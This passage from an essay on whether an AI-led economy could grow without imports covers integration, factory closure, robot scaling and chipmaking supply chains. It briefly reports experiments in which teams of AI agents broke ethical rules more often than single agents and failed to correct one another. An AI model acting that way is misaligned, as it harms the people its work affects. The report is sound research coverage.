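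Integration served Intel well for a long time, so its later trouble does not prove that the structure was a mistake. Intel's factories relied mainly on sales of its own processors for personal computers and servers. TSMC's factories also made chips for phones, and then for AI, which gave TSMC more orders to learn from and more money for the next factory. An integrated leader would run a similar risk in any industry where its own demand was smaller than the rest of the world's.

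Even the largest chipmakers did not try to build their own lithography machines. In 2012, when ASML needed money to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography, Intel, TSMC and Samsung helped pay for the research and together bought 23% of the company.

### SpaceX and the case for making more

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, makes most of each rocket in house and has succeeded in an industry that relied on layers of contractors. In 2011 NASA estimated that developing the Falcon 9 rocket would have cost about $4.0 billion under its traditional methods, or $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million. Ashlee Vance's biography *Elon Musk* (2015) describes an engineer who was quoted $120,000 for an actuator, a device that moves a part of the rocket, and built one for $3,900.

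Coase's theory fits this case well. Rocket parts had few suppliers and few buyers, so there was little competition to bring down prices, and every design change meant another negotiation. SpaceX engineers could redesign a part and have colleagues make it within days. But integration probably accounts for only part of the saving, because SpaceX also worked under fixed-price contracts and chose a simple design. It still bought its microchips and raw materials, which were sold in large, competitive markets.

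A leading AI economy that replaced imports could hope for similar savings on overpriced parts that competent engineers can design from scratch. It should expect to save much less by making its own chips or rubber, because chipmakers have knowledge, and rubber producers have growing conditions, that it lacks.

### Can AI run a larger firm?

Hayek's argument depends on local knowledge being hard to move. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can record much of this knowledge and let headquarters act on it. They model a firm with a central office and several local managers, such as the managers of a chain of cafés. If only the manager knows what the neighbourhood likes, the manager should own the café, because an owner has more reason to learn about customers. If AI can pass that knowledge to headquarters, central ownership may become better, and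 it is certain to be better in their model if:

*c > (N ÷ K) × (1 + a × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))*

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number that headquarters has the capacity to coordinate. The benefit of coordination, c, is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters runs the cafés together. Autonomy, a, is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could obtain without headquarters. For 100 cafés and an autonomy of 0.2, the condition becomes:

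| Cafés that headquarters can coordinate | Benefit of coordination needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

If a human head office can keep track of only ten cafés, coordination would have to bring an implausibly large benefit to meet this condition. With an AI that can follow all the cafés, coordination has to add only a fifth to the value of managers' effort.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples of central control over local decisions from before modern AI. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions will remain better where a situation is too rare for AI to have learned from, or where a signal takes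 too long to arrive.

Walmart is good evidence that computers can centralize decisions, but it bought its goods from independent manufacturers and shared its sales data with them. Better information can therefore make a retailer larger without vertical integration. In chipmaking, writing knowledge down as design rules helped firms to separate. Coase anticipated this in a footnote about the telephone, which could make firms larger or smaller depending on whether it reduced the cost of managing more than the cost of using markets. AI could also have either effect, because agents that can supervise a factory can also compare suppliers and negotiate contracts.

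AI also cannot record knowledge it has no access to. A leading economy's AI could learn everything that economy's engineers know about running an ASML lithography machine and still have no information on how Zeiss, ASML's German supplier, polishes the machine's mirrors.

AI might more completely solve the separate problem of weak incentives. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, imagines a company whose workers are all copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across most tasks. The copies all want what the chief executive wants, so they would not hide information or compete for budgets, and a division would cut its costs even if it could not keep the savings. Dai argues that companies could then grow far larger, and sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not control everything.

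Part of the gain would come from removing the markup that one monopoly charges another. Suppose one monopolist makes a robot's motor for $20 and another puts it into a robot at no extra cost. Buyers would take 100 robots if robots were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. The motor maker earns the most by charging $60, and the robot maker then earns the most by charging $80 and selling 20 robots. Together they earn $1,200. If they merge, the motor costs the combined firm only $20, so it earns the most by charging $60 for the robot. It sells 40 robots and earns $1,600, and buyers benefit from the lower price. Human firms can also gain from such mergers, but Dai thinks the cost of managing a huge workforce limits how much they can merge.

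Dai expected countries that put their whole economy under one AGI to outcompete those that did not, though he admitted that many intellectuals had once expected the same of Soviet planning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the plans of the large companies he had worked for were too complex for him to understand easily. Explaining such a plan would take a lot of effort even if every worker shared the company's goals. Dai answered that each division could run like a separate company with its own accounts, and the chief executive could intervene only when that would add value. Williamson thought head offices could not stick to this arrangement, but a division of loyal AIs would have no savings of its own to protect.

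Shah also objected that if each division became the only producer in its field, nobody could tell whether a rival would do better. This objection is harder to answer. Ford had this problem with its steel, and loyal workers would not have solved it. A country could avoid it by keeping several competing firms in each industry, though they would duplicate some work.

Dai remained unsure partly because Hanson had remarked that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", and Dai had not found an explanation of what else Hanson thought was necessary. Information is one candidate. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives the example of doily makers who know that customers exist but still have to find them. They would have the same difficulty even if buyers and sellers wished each other well.

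Experiments with teams of AI agents support parts of both views. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to simulated consultancies and software companies staffed by AI. The teams achieved business goals better than single agents but broke ethical rules more often, although developers had trained the individual models to follow such rules. Agents working on a small part of a problem overlooked rules that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

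*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else, as a cause of such failures. It concludes much as Naumov and Tao (2025) did, who found that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility. Human organizations do much the same when they put one person in charge of safety.

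These studies measured ethical conduct, not engineering, and the teams were tiny compared with a car company. But keeping dust out of a chip factory, like behaving ethically, is required at every stage, and each team can easily leave it to the next. If AI teams neglect such requirements, a very large AI company will need inspectors and rules, whose costs will rise with its size. The better business results still suggest that AI organizations can grow considerably before these costs outweigh the benefits.

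### AI companies as their own suppliers

AI companies are already taking over some of their suppliers' work, mostly in chip design and electricity generation. Google has used AI chips it designed itself since 2015, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was designing chips with the American company Broadcom. Google still relies on TSMC to manufacture its chips. Musk's AI company xAI installed gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis, and Google's owner Alphabet agreed in December 2025 to buy the power developer Intersect. xAI and Alphabet buy their generating equipment from manufacturers.

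The most ambitious attempt is Terafab, a joint venture of SpaceX and Musk's car company Tesla. It plans to make, package and test processors and memory on one site in Texas, with more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. That is over six times the floor area of the Rouge. The first phase will cost $16.8 billion. The processors are for Tesla's robots and vehicles and for SpaceX's planned data centres in space.

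Dependence on outside suppliers gives Tesla a reason to want its own chip factory. *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026) reports that Tesla's next AI chip, AI5, may miss its 2027 date for volume production, partly because a design partner gave its limited share of TSMC's capacity to more profitable orders from customers such as Microsoft and Google. Terafab also hopes to complete each cycle of designing, making and testing a chip in a few weeks instead of six to nine months. SpaceX benefited from redesigning its rockets with similar speed.

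Terafab will depend on other companies for nearly everything it needs to make a chip. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) reported that Terafab is licensing Intel's manufacturing process and has begun ordering equipment from four toolmakers.

| What Terafab or Tesla needs | Supplier |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Intel (United States) |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) |
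| Other chipmaking tools | Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| AI5 chips in the meantime | TSMC (Taiwan) and Samsung (South Korea), with Intel as a possible backup |

Terafab has told ASML that it may need up to 100 extreme ultraviolet machines by 2030, at a cost of about $40 billion, according to the Chinese technology news site 快科技 in *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026). ASML delivered 48 in 2025, so 100 would take about two years to produce at that rate. ASML has left most of the order out of its internal forecasts because it considers Musk's plan too aggressive. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reported that demand for ASML's machines is likely to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028 in any case, so Tesla would no longer have to wait for TSMC to make its chips but would have to wait for ASML's machines.

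Finding enough demand to fill the factory may be difficult too. Terafab's eventual target is a million wafers (the discs on which factories make chips) a month, and the 700,000 for memory could rival Samsung's entire estimated capacity for the main type of computer memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. Suppliers and analysts doubted both the schedule and the demand, Hsiao (2026) found in *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*. If Musk's companies needed fewer chips than planned, Terafab would have to find outside customers, as Intel has tried to do. Musk has already suggested subletting factory space, Shilov (2026) reported in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*.

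Musk aims for volume production at Terafab by the third quarter of 2028 but puts "big error bars" on that date, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). TSMC, which has far more experience, does not expect its own proposed factory in the next county to start production until 2031. *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that tools and equipment account for $14 billion, or 62%, of that factory's cost. Terafab has already postponed delivery of its first lithography machine from late 2026 to early 2027 because its test line is not ready. If it still meets Musk's date, a newcomer will have learned to run an advanced chip factory remarkably quickly, but it will have done so with a licensed process and machines it cannot build.

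## Whether automated industry can reproduce itself without imports

To keep growing without imports, an economy needs industries that can together produce every machine they use, including the kinds Terafab has to buy. An industrial system's *closure* is the share of its parts, energy and know-how that it can produce itself. Engineers have studied closure most thoroughly for factories on the Moon, where every imported part would have to arrive by rocket.

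### From von Neumann's machine to a lunar factory

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine picks up one part at a time, puts back any it does not need, and joins the others until it has built a second machine. It then copies the tape for the new machine and switches it on. The tape describes only the machine, which can copy the tape without a description of it. This answered the objection of some people that self-copying was impossible because the machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on.

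But von Neumann's machine is supplied with ready-made parts. A 1980 NASA summer study examined whether a factory could make the parts too. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would mine lunar soil and make 100 tons of its own components a year. The heaviest items were the chemical plant, at 15 to 76 tons, and a roof of solar cells, at 22 tons. The study team called these figures crude estimates and offered the design only as a proof of principle.

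The team distinguished three kinds of closure. A factory has parts closure if it can make and assemble every part it contains, energy closure if it can generate all the power it needs, and information closure if it can control all the work without outside help. A lunar factory that relied on operators on Earth would lack information closure even if it made every part. Capable AI could replace those operators, but it would still need the technical knowledge to make each part.

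Making a missing part within a factory can create a need for other new parts, because the machine that makes it has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 types of part, and the machinery for making each type adds half a new type on average. The factory would then need 2,000 types in total. If each type added 0.9 of a new one, the total would be 10,000, and if each added one or more, the total would grow without limit.

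Earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which Freitas and Gilbreath cite, had concluded that 90% to 96% closure was possible. Engineers called the remaining 4% to 10% "vitamin parts", after the nutrients that people need in small amounts but cannot make themselves. The usual examples were microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. These estimates were for factories that made other products, not copies of themselves. They also measured closure by weight, which is what matters for a rocket. Chips are light but expensive, so the same factory would have lower closure by value.

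The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain all its chemical elements. It used three different assumptions about what the factory would make:

| Mix of materials in the output | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram of output, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Materials that an average person uses, except fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
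| American industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for 90% closure. The last few percent required much more soil because they included rare elements, and the team greatly reduced that amount by designing machines that needed fewer of them. A leading economy could likewise design machines that need fewer of the materials it has to import.

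The world economy has no outside suppliers, so it shows that full closure is possible with several billion workers and every country's know-how. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) argue that full closure must be possible because all the factories in the United States can together make more factories. They also credit Ford's River Rouge with nearly complete closure in making cars. Neither example is convincing, because American factories contain foreign machines and the Rouge made cars rather than copies of itself. The world economy doesn't show how much smaller a self-sufficient economy could be, and Freitas and Gilbreath reported that nobody knew the minimum size.

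### Why 96% closure is not enough

Suppose a leading economy makes a share *c* of each new plant at home and can import parts worth *M* a year. Imported parts make up the remaining 1 − *c*, so:

*new plant per year ≤ M ÷ (1 − c)*

At 96% closure, each dollar of imports supports $25 of new plant. But if imports stay fixed, the economy can add only the same amount of plant each year, so its growth is linear instead of exponential.

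The next table shows a leader that starts with $1 trillion of plant, could double it every year if it had enough parts, and can import $40 billion of parts a year. The figures are in trillions of dollars.

| Years from start | Plant at 96% closure | Plant at 99% closure | Plant at full closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 36 | 1,024 |

Raising closure from 96% to 99% lets the leader keep doubling for only two more years. Wear tightens the limit. If a tenth of the plant wears out each year and replacements need the same imported parts, a leader with 96% closure can never have more than $10 trillion of plant, because replacements would then use up all its imports.

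Growth can stay exponential if imports grow as well, but foreign suppliers then limit its rate. If they can expand by only 20% a year, the leader's industry will eventually grow by only 20% a year, even if its own factories could have grown faster.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013), in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, found the same difficulty in a model of lunar industry. Nearly full closure is much easier than full closure, because chip factories need so much heavy equipment. But an industry that grows exponentially would need so many chips within a few decades that launching them from Earth would become too expensive. They therefore proposed starting with crude machines like those of the 1700s and improving them in stages. The lunar industry would build its own lithography machines in its fourth generation and make chips in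 its fifth. They thought this could take about 20 years and as little as 12 tons of equipment from Earth.

The plan has engineers on Earth supply the knowledge for every stage, so it is encouraging for a leader that already knows how to make everything. A leader cut off from ASML would lack some of that knowledge.

### How fast factories could double

If the leader could reproduce its industry without imports, its growth would depend on how quickly its factories could make more factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology, robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves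 in days or weeks. The last estimate relies on trends in how industries improve with experience and on comparisons with living things.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reached a similar figure for robot factories. He took government data on what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 and what equipment they held, replaced human workers with robots and chips, and calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. In this calculation, output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years after he allowed for construction time. Growing this fast would require reinvesting nearly all output, whereas Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce. If only half were reinvested, output would double every 20 months.

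Binder found that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely slow growth. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would have a larger effect, bringing the doubling time closer to two years.

However, Binder assumes that the automated economy makes every input itself. He therefore estimates how fast a fully closed economy could grow, not whether the United States could achieve closure. Lithography machines are such a small part of total output that they hardly affect the growth rate he estimates, yet the economy could not keep expanding without them.

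Binder also expects a slow start. Today's economy has few robots and not enough machine tools to make them, so total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Davidson acknowledges in the Forethought essay that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. Binder criticizes one widely cited forecast, that AI will add about 1% to American GDP over a decade, for assuming that AI will hardly improve on what it could do in 2023. Binder has a better argument against the objection that some tasks will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. The workers would need suitable skills, but they could learn many of them while more robots were being built. A leader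 has less room to reallocate an imported part. It can divert magnets from cars to robots, for example, but only until robots are using all of them.

### What sets the floor

Construction time limits growth because the factories that open today are ones that builders started earlier, when the economy was smaller. If builders have to commit all the materials at the start:

*actual doubling time = doubling time with instant construction × 2<sup>(construction time ÷ actual doubling time)</sup>*

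The table applies this to factories that could double output in a year if construction were instant, and to factories ten times as productive.

| Construction time | Doubling time | Doubling time if factories are ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 3.7 months |
| 1 year | 19 months | 5.5 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 8.5 months |

Construction delays matter more as factories become more productive. If factories take two years to build, making them ten times as productive shortens the time output takes to double by a factor of less than three. Davidson thinks output might eventually double every week. If factories took a month to build, they would need to be so productive that, without the construction delay, output would double in about nine hours.

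In another example, from the lunar study, each factory takes a year to copy itself, so there are 512 factories after ten working years, including a year to set up the first. Freitas and Gilbreath also calculate that there would be 12,367 if all the factories worked on one copy at a time and doubling the number of factories halved the time per copy. More factories can supply parts faster, but they cannot make concrete set sooner or shorten a test that has to run for a month.

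Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that, with unlimited funding, a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting a Western car factory could take only 6 to 10 months. A Western leader would therefore grow faster at first by converting old factories, but it would eventually run out of them.

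A finished building also needs people or machines that can run it well. The American company Agility has a target of 10,000 humanoid robots a year for its factory, but Denain and Rivière put current output at 150 to 500. Weak demand may explain part of the gap. During the Second World War, when demand was almost unlimited, growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, which means output doubled about every eight months, but most of the workers and car factories already existed. AI could learn faster than wartime managers did and copy what it learned to every factory at once, but it would still have to run the machines to find out which adjustments work.

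Wear constrains a fast-growing economy less than one with fixed imports. If machines last ten years and their number doubles every year, the machines wearing out were built when the economy was about a thousandth of its present size. Wear would slow growth seriously only if machines lasted little longer than one doubling time. Robots that work around the clock might wear out nearly that fast if doubling times stayed near a year, since their joints take a lot of strain.

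### What robots can do in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year. Most are arms that repeat programmed movements for tasks such as welding car bodies. They can work for long periods unaided, but engineers usually have to reprogram them when the product changes.

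Robots have been helping to make other robots for more than forty years. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a Japanese factory that the robot maker Fanuc was about to open, where robots would build robots with only 100 people supervising. This did not set off explosive growth, and Denain and Rivière estimate that production of robotic arms now doubles only about every eight years. According to Binder, growth was slow because the arms could not see or think, so programming them was too expensive for most jobs. If he is right, better AI would remove the main obstacle to faster growth.

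Humanoid robots are meant to do a wider range of work, but few do much of it yet. IDC (2026), a market research firm, reported in April that more than 85% were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, data collection and research still accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, compared with 13% for manufacturing and 5% for logistics. Smart Analytics Global, another firm, put industrial and commercial uses above 70%, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The figures could be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that companies hire for shows or use as shop guides.

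Some humanoid robots do work in factories. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that groups of AgiBot's G2 robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. A two-armed wheeled robot from Galbot passed its acceptance test at the battery maker CATL in March. A Chinese industry report claims that humanoids have moved beyond small trials into routine use, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes manufacturers as using them on trial lines. Shipment figures cannot show which description is right, because they do not measure how long a robot works before a person has to help it.

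Even the number of shipments is uncertain. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 humanoid robots and IDC nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). The Chinese industry report's figure was more than 40,000 from China alone, perhaps because it used a broader definition. All three counts are tiny compared with the human workforce. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 shipments for the whole year. If production then doubled every year, manufacturers would need about eleven years to make 100 million.

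### Where the robots and their parts come from

China leads in both making and using robots. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The United States installed about 38,500 (李, *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*, 2026). Smart Analytics Global credits Chinese companies with more than 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. The American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

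*China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) relays an industry report's claim that China can make everything from key chips and components to complete humanoids. But Chinese industry still buys from foreign companies. They supplied 45% of the industrial robots installed in China in 2025, and their sales there grew faster than those of Chinese suppliers. Some of these companies build robots in China, so the 45% figure overstates imports.

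China's position varies from one part to another:

| Part | What it does in a robot | Main producers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision gears | Turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement | Japan, with Chinese companies expanding quickly |
| Servo motors | Move joints to exact positions | Japan, Germany and China |
| Rare-earth magnets | Make motors small and powerful | China, with over 90% of world output |
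| Lithium-ion batteries | Power robots that move around | China, with over three quarters of world output |

Gears are the nearest bottleneck. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, one of the types that humanoids use. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many gears of all kinds. But gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of chipmaking, and do not need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think gear output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

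Magnets would be harder for the United States to replace, because China also refines most of the rare earths that go into them. Musk said in April 2025 that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. The same year, Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for one Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them.

That difference in cost would not stop a leader from building robots. In Binder's example, a robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour earns back $30,000 in six weeks. At the same rate, it would earn back $131,000 in about six months. The larger disadvantage would be the time needed to build gear, magnet and battery factories, during which China could use its existing ones to make more robots.

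The gap could also grow by itself. In the Forethought essay, Davidson expects companies to build most of the first self-replicating robots outside the United States, where most factories and manual workers already are. Each generation would then build the next in the same places. An American lead in AI would reverse this only if the United States used it to build factories at home faster than other countries used American AI to expand theirs.

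## Chips and chipmaking equipment

An American leader could replace Chinese robot parts by paying more. The foreign suppliers behind an advanced chip are much harder to replace.

### One chip and its suppliers

Nvidia's B300 is a leading AI chip that costs roughly $40,000. American engineers design it with software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors. A factory coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it, and prints part of the layout onto it with a lithography machine. Other machines etch away material, add metal and insulation, and measure the result. After repeating this for dozens of layers, the factory cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Packaging then joins two of these dies to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which must sit very close to the dies to supply data fast enough.

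A few companies dominate each stage. The shares below are approximate and mostly refer to 2025.

| Stage | Leading companies | Share of world market |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | Three quarters |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan) | Half |
| Photoresist for advanced chips | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others (Japan) | Nine tenths |
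| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Contract manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70% |
| HBM | SK Hynix (South Korea) | Over half |
| Packaging of AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most |

The United States is strong in design software and in chipmaking tools other than lithography, and it has an HBM producer in Micron. It would mainly have to replace Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and Taiwanese manufacturing. China would have to replace something at almost every stage. TrendForce reported in March 2026 that Chinese industry leaders had named design software, wafers and manufacturing equipment as the areas where the United States has tried to hold China back. A bloc of the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have very little to replace, because it contains the leading companies at every stage.

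### Why the lithography machine is hard to copy

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a 200,000°C plasma. The plasma gives off EUV light, which is focused by mirrors that take months to make. The machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). It has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

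A rival cannot order the same components because ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. Zeiss makes the mirrors in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. ASML bought the light-source maker Cymer outright in 2013.

The machine is ready only when its slowest part is ready. Suppose it has 100 parts that are hard to copy, and engineers have a 95% chance of copying each one within five years. If the chances are independent, the engineers have a 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6%, chance of copying all 100 in time. A leader with millions of AI engineers could put a large team on every part. If that raised the chance for each part to 99.9%, the chance of copying all 100 would be 90%. Larger teams help only where more engineers speed up the work, which may not be true of polishing a mirror.

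Much of the knowledge is also unwritten. China's government has built an EUV prototype in Shenzhen with the help of former ASML engineers. People close to the project told Reuters that without those engineers, copying the machines would have been nearly impossible. About 100 recent graduates there take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk, and staff who succeed get a bonus.

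A machine that works in a laboratory may still be useless in a factory. ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV did not go on sale until 2019. During those years ASML depended on chipmakers to run real wafers and find out what went wrong. The AI Futures Project recounts that the manager responsible for EUV at TSMC described ASML and TSMC as "one team".

### What national self-sufficiency would cost

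In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that giving every major region its own complete chip supply chain would require at least $1 trillion in upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The estimate predates the boom in AI chips, and recent projects suggest that a single country could now spend that much.

TSMC's expansion in Phoenix, Arizona, is a $265 billion project, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). It covers chip manufacturing and some packaging, but not the industries that make the machines and materials. The three main producers of high-bandwidth memory will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories by 2030, according to Epoch AI. An American supply chain that also included wafers, photoresist and lithography would therefore probably cost $1 trillion or more. Over ten years,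 $1 trillion is about 0.3% of American output, so the government could afford it.

TSMC's Arizona project, announced in 2020, also shows roughly how long the work takes. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that the first factory was still increasing production in July 2026, after five years of construction at the site. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second factory in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. According to GeekRadar, the target for volume production at the second factory is the second half of 2027, so installing and adjusting the equipment should take about a year. TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory on December 4, 2026, but did not announce when it would start production.

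TSMC's Arizona site is already supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). But its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was just over NT$40 billion, about 3% of TSMC's total of NT$1.2 trillion, according to 何 (2026) in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*. Nvidia's first B300-generation chips from Arizona still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. TSMC has begun building a packaging plant in Arizona that would end those flights, but the site would still need Dutch machines and a Taiwanese company to run them.

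### China under export controls

China is the closest thing to an experiment in forced self-sufficiency. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has never let ASML sell China an EUV machine, and since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to many other tools and chips.

The experiment is only partial, because China kept buying whatever equipment it could. The AI Futures Project counts about 180 older lithography machines that China imported between 2021 and 2024. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that each foreign toolmaker it examined more than doubled the share of its revenue from Chinese state-owned companies between 2022 and 2024. These imports gave Chinese chipmakers less reason to use domestic machines than they would have had in autarky, but also gave their engineers foreign machines to study.

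Chinese toolmakers have advanced quickly in most areas. They supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Their share was over 40% for etching and depositing thin films, but only 18% for lithography, mostly machines for older chips and packaging.

The most advanced lithography machines that China has begun to produce use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, the generation before EUV. An immersion DUV machine puts a thin layer of water over the wafer to sharpen the image. It can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC has produced since 2018, by printing a layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes time and creates more defects. China planned to make about five of them in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML supplies about 130 a year.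 Many critical parts came from Japan, and late deliveries of parts limited production to five. A domestic machine that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been testing resembles one that ASML introduced in 2008.

China's EUV effort is much further from production. The Shenzhen prototype has generated light since early 2025, but Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that it had not yet exposed a wafer. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with a claimed 90% of its parts made in China. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that its output is 15 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for ASML's. If printing speed depended only on power, a machine that printed 200 wafers an hour with ASML's source would print five an hour with this one.

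Forecasts of when China will succeed differ by more than a decade:

| Source of forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's target | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | The same | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | EUV machines in large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips | 2037 to 2044 |

The forecasts differ mostly because some are about prototypes and others are about commercial production. A prototype could make a few working chips in 2030 with commercial production following only in the late 2030s, since ASML's machines took most of a decade to get from one to the other. Korean specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also attributed some of the publicity around prototypes to politics and the search for funding.

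The AI Futures Project estimated its dates by adding the time ASML needed to various starting points for China, so they rest on thin evidence from one company's history. China already knows which approach works and can skip ASML's early attempt to make EUV light from xenon instead of tin, but its suppliers are weaker than ASML's were. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf led the world in their fields before work on EUV began, while Chinese companies have barely started on EUV photoresists.

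### How much computing power China gets

Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's chips will have the same total theoretical processing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip first sold in 2022, while Nvidia's will match 23 million. Huawei will therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

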